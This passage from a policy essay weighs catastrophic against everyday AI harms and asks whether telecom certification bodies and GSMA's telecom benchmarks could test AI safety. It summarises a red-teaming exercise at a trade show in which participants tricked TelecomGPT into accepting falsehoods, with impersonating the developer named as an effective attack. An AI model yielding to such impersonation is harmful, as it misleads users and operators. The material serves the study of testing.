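The severity of a disaster is also a reason to guard against it even when it is unlikely. Suppose a disaster that would kill 100 million people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, enough to justify expensive precautions. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year. Nobody can reliably tell which probability is closer to the truth, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It added that this uncertainty is not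 evidence of safety. The argument therefore supports serious spending on extreme risks, but it doesn't justify devoting nearly all of a safety standard to them.

### The case for harms people already feel

The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, say AI systems are already enabling discrimination and surveillance, and that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Gill warned in a United Nations release that where skills and institutions are missing, AI can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind. According to eTrade for all, Lacina Koné, head of the digital development alliance Smart Africa, said at the Geneva dialogue that people care about their work, health, schooling and public services, and that AI is only a tool for improving them.

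Turobov and colleagues give this position some statistical support. The African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Pacific trade forum APEC and the G20 shared ten priorities, among them work, education, gender equality and climate policy. ASEAN's documents also cover the region's 117 million informal workers, who tend to fall outside rules for formal companies. For example, a street vendor who loses income because an app ranks her last has no employer to hold responsible.

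However, APEC and the G20 include the United States, so their documents do not reflect only the Global South's views. The sample also ends in 2024, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems, and governments may have changed their priorities since. In Bridgetown, representatives of small states wanted both investment at home and human control of frontier models. Some of the broader aims also serve governments more than citizens. Requiring data to stay in the country can protect people from foreign companies, but it can also make the data easier for their own police to search.

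The two cases differ less on the facts than on where limited attention should go. A committee with 20 experts and a year to work can't write good tests for everything. The experts whom frontier developers pay will naturally start with the dangers their employers study, and nobody pays as many experts to work on Twi.

### Could one standard cover both?

**Language** is the easiest omission to fix, because fixing it requires no new definition of safety. A standard that limits unsafe answers could apply the limit to each language separately. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's prompts are in English, where 0.1% of its answers are unsafe, and 1% are in Swahili, where 10% are unsafe. The overall rate is about 0.2%, so the chatbot would easily pass a 1% limit applied to all its answers together.

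A large developer could afford to test each major model in 100 languages. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A reviewer who graded one answer a minute would need 50 hours per language, or 5,000 hours for 100 languages, which is less than three years of one person's work. Finding qualified reviewers and writing prompts about local dangers would take longer, and small developers would need help with the cost.

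Discrimination is harder because countries define it differently. American regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which a selection process looks suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If an AI tool shortlists 50% of men, it should shortlist at least 40% of women. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said a standard following this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain. A global standard could still specify how to measure the two rates and leave each country to set the limit. Companies would have to meet different limits in different markets, but could use the same test data.

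Testing a model before release can't show how it will affect jobs. The same translation tool may help one company serve more customers and lead another to dismiss its translators. Labour law, unemployment insurance and retraining can address these effects once they occur. A safety standard could at most require large developers to publish data on how customers use their models, which would help governments anticipate changes in employment.

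Dependence on foreign suppliers is mainly a matter for contracts. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". The switch would be of limited use to a hospital that couldn't work without the model, so the contract or the country's own rules would also have to provide a fallback. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse its terms and lose little revenue. Refusing would be harder if all the Caribbean governments bought together and insisted on the same terms, as the GSM operators did with their suppliers. Few countries in the Global South have a market large enough to bargain alone, as India did over 5G.

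## Whether bodies led by network operators can test AI systems

Network operators do business in nearly every country, including those too small to bargain with an AI developer, and they have tested other companies' products for decades. Since 1999 they have shared a certification scheme for phones, and they later added one for the security of network equipment. Their trade association, the GSMA, now tests AI models too, but its tests measure a model's knowledge of telecom, which does not show whether the model is safe.

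### Shared tests for phones

In the early days of mobile phones, each operator tested new phones itself before allowing them on its network, according to the Global Certification Forum (GCF). In 1995 the European Community announced a directive to harmonise the legal requirements for selling phones, but the directive did not cover how well a phone worked with a network. Operators formed a task force to fill this gap in 1997, and manufacturers soon joined. On 24 August 1999, ten operators and eight manufacturers met in London and agreed on GCF's principles. Members try to reach consensus, and if they have to vote, a proposal needs majorities of both the operators and the manufacturers. This resembles the rule that Mueller and Yoo suggest for AI standards, except that GCF gives consumers no vote.

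A manufacturer first works out which tests apply to its phone, as Nielsen (2014) explains in *GCF Antenna Testing*. It then has the phone tested in a laboratory against 3GPP's specifications and tries it on live networks. Once it has evidence for every requirement, it declares the phone certified, and GCF adds the phone to a public list. Before a new 3GPP test counts towards certification, GCF members check that it works on actual test equipment, according to RCR Wireless News' *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem*.

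Certification is voluntary, but most manufacturers want it. Nielsen found that 60 of the 69 phones on sale on the website of Carphone Warehouse, a British retailer, in August 2013 were certified. Of the other nine, five were iPhones and four were mostly cheap GSM phones. Apple was important enough to stay outside the shared scheme, but it still had to run the tests, and it gave its results to each operator separately.

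North American operators have a similar scheme, PTCRB. One laboratory can serve both PTCRB and GCF. Bureau Veritas, for example, offers conformance tests, radio performance measurements and field trials for the two schemes (*PTCRB and GCF Testing*).

A certificate covers only what members have agreed to test. GCF, for example, did not test phones for GEA-1 until years after the cipher was banned. In 2014, 3GPP had not yet set limits for 4G antenna performance, so laboratories could measure a phone's antenna but could not fail the phone for missing a 3GPP limit.

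### From a security test to a purchase

GCF mainly checks compatibility, which manufacturers want anyway. NESAS, the security scheme that GSMA runs with 3GPP's help, is a closer precedent for AI safety. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2023) describes how NESAS works.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new base station. 3GPP has written security requirements for this kind of equipment, with a test for each. The manufacturer assesses how it designs, builds and updates its products, then chooses an auditor from a panel that GSMA has appointed. The auditors check whether its procedures are adequate and whether its engineers follow them. Only the auditors see the internal documents, so the manufacturer can show customers that its procedures are adequate and followed without revealing trade secrets.

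The base station then goes to a laboratory. GSMA's *FS.14 v2.3 NESAS Security Test Laboratory Accreditation* (2023) requires the laboratory to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and authorised to do NESAS work. The laboratory looks for evidence that the manufacturer used the audited procedures for this product, runs 3GPP's tests and writes a report.

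The manufacturer receives the report and decides who else may see it, according to Converge Digest. An operator can make the report a condition of purchase. The scheme depends on operators doing so, because it is voluntary and GSMA does not itself certify the equipment.

The report describes the version that the laboratory tested. An update a month later could introduce a new weakness, and the earlier audit of the manufacturer's procedures makes this less likely but can't rule it out. GSMA's slides from 2023 show that the manufacturer also chooses its auditor and signs its own contract with the laboratory, so the auditor and the laboratory both have a reason to please it. NESAS limits this problem by fixing the tests in advance and accrediting the laboratories. The White House accord neither fixes the tests for AI auditors in advance nor requires the auditors to be accredited.

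NESAS also does not cover how an operator designs and runs its network. If the Salt Typhoon hackers got in through the operators' own poor security, a perfect report on every product would not have kept them out. One of the scheme's stated aims is to avoid security rules that differ by country. This saves manufacturers from repeating tests, but it also gives the industry an interest in persuading governments that its own baseline is enough.

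GCF and NESAS have agreed-upon tests, laboratories with access to the product, and buyers who can reject it. A manufacturer whose product fails the tests loses orders, which works like the penalty in the safety game described earlier. Operators have reason to be strict because a faulty phone brings complaints and a hacked base station can disrupt their service. An operator would also suffer if an AI model misconfigured its network. But if the same model helped a stranger make a weapon, the operator would suffer no more than anyone else, so it has much less reason to insist on a test for that.

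### GSMA's benchmarks

GSMA launched its Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks on 25 February 2025 with support from operators including Deutsche Telekom and SK Telecom. GSMA (2025) promised to evaluate models for capability, energy efficiency and safety. The first version had two telecom tests, one general mathematics test and one logic test. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first, with 74.9% on telecom questions but only 38.9% on classifying 3GPP documents, according to GSMA. GPT-4 was already almost two years old, and its scores are now only of historical interest.

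For the second version of the GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks, in October 2025, 12 operators submitted 34 tasks they wanted AI to do. Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi led the network configuration group, and AT&T and Huawei led the troubleshooting group. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 65.55 (GSMA, 2025). It scored 80 on finding the causes of faults but only 27 on TeleYAML, in which a model turns an engineer's request into a configuration file. Another AI model graded the TeleYAML answers, while the other four tests had one correct answer per question. Powell, in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, called the TeleYAML results a critical challenge for automation.

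GSMA expanded the project in March 2026 and renamed it Open Telco AI. GSMA's current suite contains 16,866 questions in seven datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 10,000 | Answer multiple-choice questions about telecom and its standards |
| 3GPP-TSG | 3,780 | Match technical text to the 3GPP group responsible for it |
| TeleMath | 1,500 | Solve telecom engineering problems |
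| TeleLogs | 586 | Find the cause of a network fault |
| TeleTables | 500 | Interpret tables from 3GPP specifications |
| srsRANBench | 300 | Answer questions about an open-source radio network |
| ORANBench | 200 | Answer questions about O-RAN's specifications |

TeleYAML, the hardest test, is not among the seven. Leaving it out raises a model's average even if the model has not improved. GPT-5's average in October 2025 would have been 75.2 without it.

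Models trained specifically for telecom now lead the leaderboard. Khalifa University's TelecomGPT-R1 took first place in June 2026 with an average of 89.6% (Middle East AI News, *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard*, 2026). The margins reported in *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) imply scores of 75.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% for GPT-5. AT&T's OTel 2.0 took the lead in July. All three general-purpose models have since had successors, but in September GSMA's Naresh Chouhan still maintained that frontier models perform poorly in telecom (Pearce, *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*, 2026).

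### How far to trust the scores

Some of the rankings depend on small samples. In January 2026 several tests used only 100 questions per model, according to the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 27 of the 100 TeleLogs questions correctly, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 38. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, the user htkong also points out that two GSMA leaderboards give quite different scores for GPT-5.

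Testing methods can also differ. Wang and colleagues gave TelecomGPT-R1 the relevant table along with each TeleTables question. They say this follows the test's original design. If other models had to answer without the table, the comparison was unfair to them. An advantage of 35 points on that one test would raise the seven-test average by five points.

The organisations that build the tests also build some of the models. AT&T co-led the troubleshooting group, and its small model then beat GPT-5 on that group's test, according to GSMA's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge Launches to Transform Network Reliability*. In November 2025, Khalifa University agreed to develop both telecom models and benchmarks with GSMA (GSMA, 2025). GSMA also supplied about 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for OTel 2.0, as Powell notes in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*.

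None of this shows that anyone cheated, since training a model on telecom documents should make it better at telecom. But the questions are public, so a developer could also train on them, deliberately or by accident. GSMA could keep some questions secret, as MLCommons does, and have an accredited laboratory run the tests, as it already requires for base stations.

### Knowing telecom is different from being safe

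Suppose an operator's AI agent is asked which base station a certain phone is using. A competence test checks whether the agent finds the right one, and a safety test checks whether it refuses to tell a stalker posing as an engineer. A more competent agent is more dangerous if it fails the safety test.

Competence matters for safety when a mistake could cut off emergency calls, but GSMA's published scores measure only competence. *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores*, released in March 2026, covers 83 models and has a column for each of the seven datasets, none of which is a safety test. It also leaves out energy use, so capability is the only one covered of the three qualities GSMA promised to evaluate in 2025. Academic work has a similar emphasis. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) added diagrams and network recordings to the usual questions, but it too tested whether models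 understand telecom.

At its 2025 trade show in Barcelona, GSMA came closer to a safety test by helping to organise a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave. About 40 developers, regulators, executives and other experts tried to trick an earlier version of TelecomGPT. The study, described in Bariah's *Building Trust in Telecom AI*, used 25 prompts designed to make the model accept false statements, such as that 6G was already in commercial use.

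Many attacks succeeded. Of these, 20.5% concerned history, 19.4% radio frequencies and 13.3% network performance, while 43.5% fell into a mixed category. The study does not report the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell what share of attacks succeeded.

Bariah found that pretending to be the model's developer was very effective, yet attacks classed as claims of authority made up only 2.5% of the successes. Perhaps few people tried this, or the study classed most such attacks by their subject. Bariah works for Khalifa University, which built the model. She sensibly recommends repeating the exercise every quarter and agreeing on standard tests. Even so, a model that never repeats a falsehood about 6G might still help a caller take over someone else's phone number.

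GSMA also publishes a Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap, which helps operators apply good practices to their own use of AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how organizations manage AI, not how to test models.

### The gaps operators could fill

**Network operations** are the most promising area for testing, since operators can recognize a dangerous mistake and bear the consequences themselves. GSMA offers a simulated 5G network in which an AI agent can change settings and diagnose faults. It runs on Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so researchers outside telecom could use it fairly easily.

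Testers could tell an agent to restore coverage at one site without affecting emergency calls, then record whether it obeyed. As with the language tests described earlier, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take 500 hours, or 25 hours if split across 20 copies of the network running at once. Agents that operate across several companies' networks would be harder to test, because one operator's simulation would not show how another company's agent reacts.

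However, GSMA's benchmarks concentrate on network operations, which account for only 16% of the industry's generative AI deployments (GSMA, 2026). Blackman (2026), in *Proof points for AI, not for telcos (Telco Diary)*, finds that AI has proved its value mostly in customer service. Testing a customer-service chatbot on 3GPP's specifications would not show whether it might give a customer's details to a fraudster.

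Operators could do much more about fraud. They have complaints, blocked messages and calling patterns that an AI developer does not see. After removing personal details, they could turn real scams into test prompts and count how often a model agrees to write something similar. But they have less reason to pay for such a test than GSM's designers had to prevent unpaid bills, because customers lose most of the money in AI scams and an operator may even earn a little from each fraudulent call.

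Operators have an advantage in testing AI systems in local languages because their call centres already employ people who speak their customers' languages and could write prompts and grade answers. Frontier developers would find this expensive to copy. GSMA lists multilingual support among its goals in *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap*, and an industry forum held a session on its "inclusive AI" work in September 2026 (TelecomTV's *GSMA on building telco-grade inclusive AI* (2026)). But GSMA's leaderboard data lists only English, and none of the seven datasets tests safety in Swahili or Hausa.

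ITU could help bring such tests to more countries. In November 2026, it signed a letter of intent with GSMA centered on Open Telco AI. The letter is not binding and has no funding or timetable, according to *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026).

Operators can contribute least to testing for dangerous capabilities. They have no special knowledge of biological weapons or of how a model might evade human control, and testing for either can require the kind of access that embedded evaluators have only begun to get. Hacking is a partial exception, because a realistic copy of a mobile network would let AI safety institutes test whether a model could break into a real one. GSMA would have to restrict access to the most detailed copies, since attackers could practise on them too.

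### Customers with little power to refuse

Operators may hesitate to criticise models they depend on. De Looper reports that Deutsche Telekom uses OpenAI's technology in live calls, network automation and customer care (*Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*, 2026), and that another operator, U Mobile, is building OpenAI's models into what it sells to businesses (*U Mobile partners with OpenAI and AWS for enterprise AI*, 2026). If a test found one of those models unsafe, the operator would have to explain the result to its customers.

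Operators also have less buying power over AI developers than they had over phone makers. Suppose a demanding safety test would cost a developer $50 million in staff time and delayed sales, and each large operator brings it $5 million in profit. The developer could easily ignore one operator that refused to buy without the test, but eleven refusing together would cost it $55 million, more than the test.

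Pearce reports that 18 operators had joined Open Telco AI by September 2026, but they joined to work on models and tests, not to buy jointly. A joint refusal to buy would be harder to organise than in 1987, when most operators were monopolies and could reject a supplier without losing customers. Today, an operator that refuses a popular model may lose business to a rival that accepts it, so each would prefer that the others refuse. Regulators might also treat an agreement to refuse as a breach of competition law.

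Operators have more control over open models, which they can run on their own computers. They can inspect the weights, retrain the model and test every update. In a 2026 Nvidia survey, 89% of telecom companies said open-source models and software were important to their AI strategy, according to Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers*.

GSMA's Louis Powell argues in the same article that open models let operators add their own safeguards and avoid suddenly losing access to a supplier's model. But an operator that uses an open model also takes on safety work that a frontier developer would otherwise do. Powell acknowledges that few AI researchers work for telecom companies outside the United States and China, and names Africa as one of the places with very little knowledge of how to build these models. The operators best placed to find failures in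 African languages may therefore struggle to fix them.

### Cloud companies, banks and insurers

Cloud companies have more leverage over developers than operators do, because they resell models to thousands of businesses and supply computing power to some developers. A cloud company could require the same independent test of every model in its catalogue, and smaller customers would benefit without having to negotiate. But Google sells its own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. A developer can also sell directly to customers if one cloud company's terms are too strict.

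Banks are more independent buyers. They lose money when fraud succeeds, and regulators expect them to control the risks of the software they use. A group of large banks could write good tests for leaks of customer data or unauthorised payments, and refuse models that failed. But like telecom operators, they would have little reason to test for dangers outside their own industry.

An insurer covers customers in many industries and pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an untested AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and testing cuts this to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $50,000, so the insurer can charge up to $150,000 less for a tested agent. Customers would then have a reason to demand the test even if no law required it. But to set that discount, the insurer needs enough accident records to know that the test predicts losses, and few such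 records exist for newer kinds of agents.

Insurance gives a much weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer has to count only 1% of the damage when it sets the price. Most of the remaining loss would fall on people who had neither bought the policy nor used the model.
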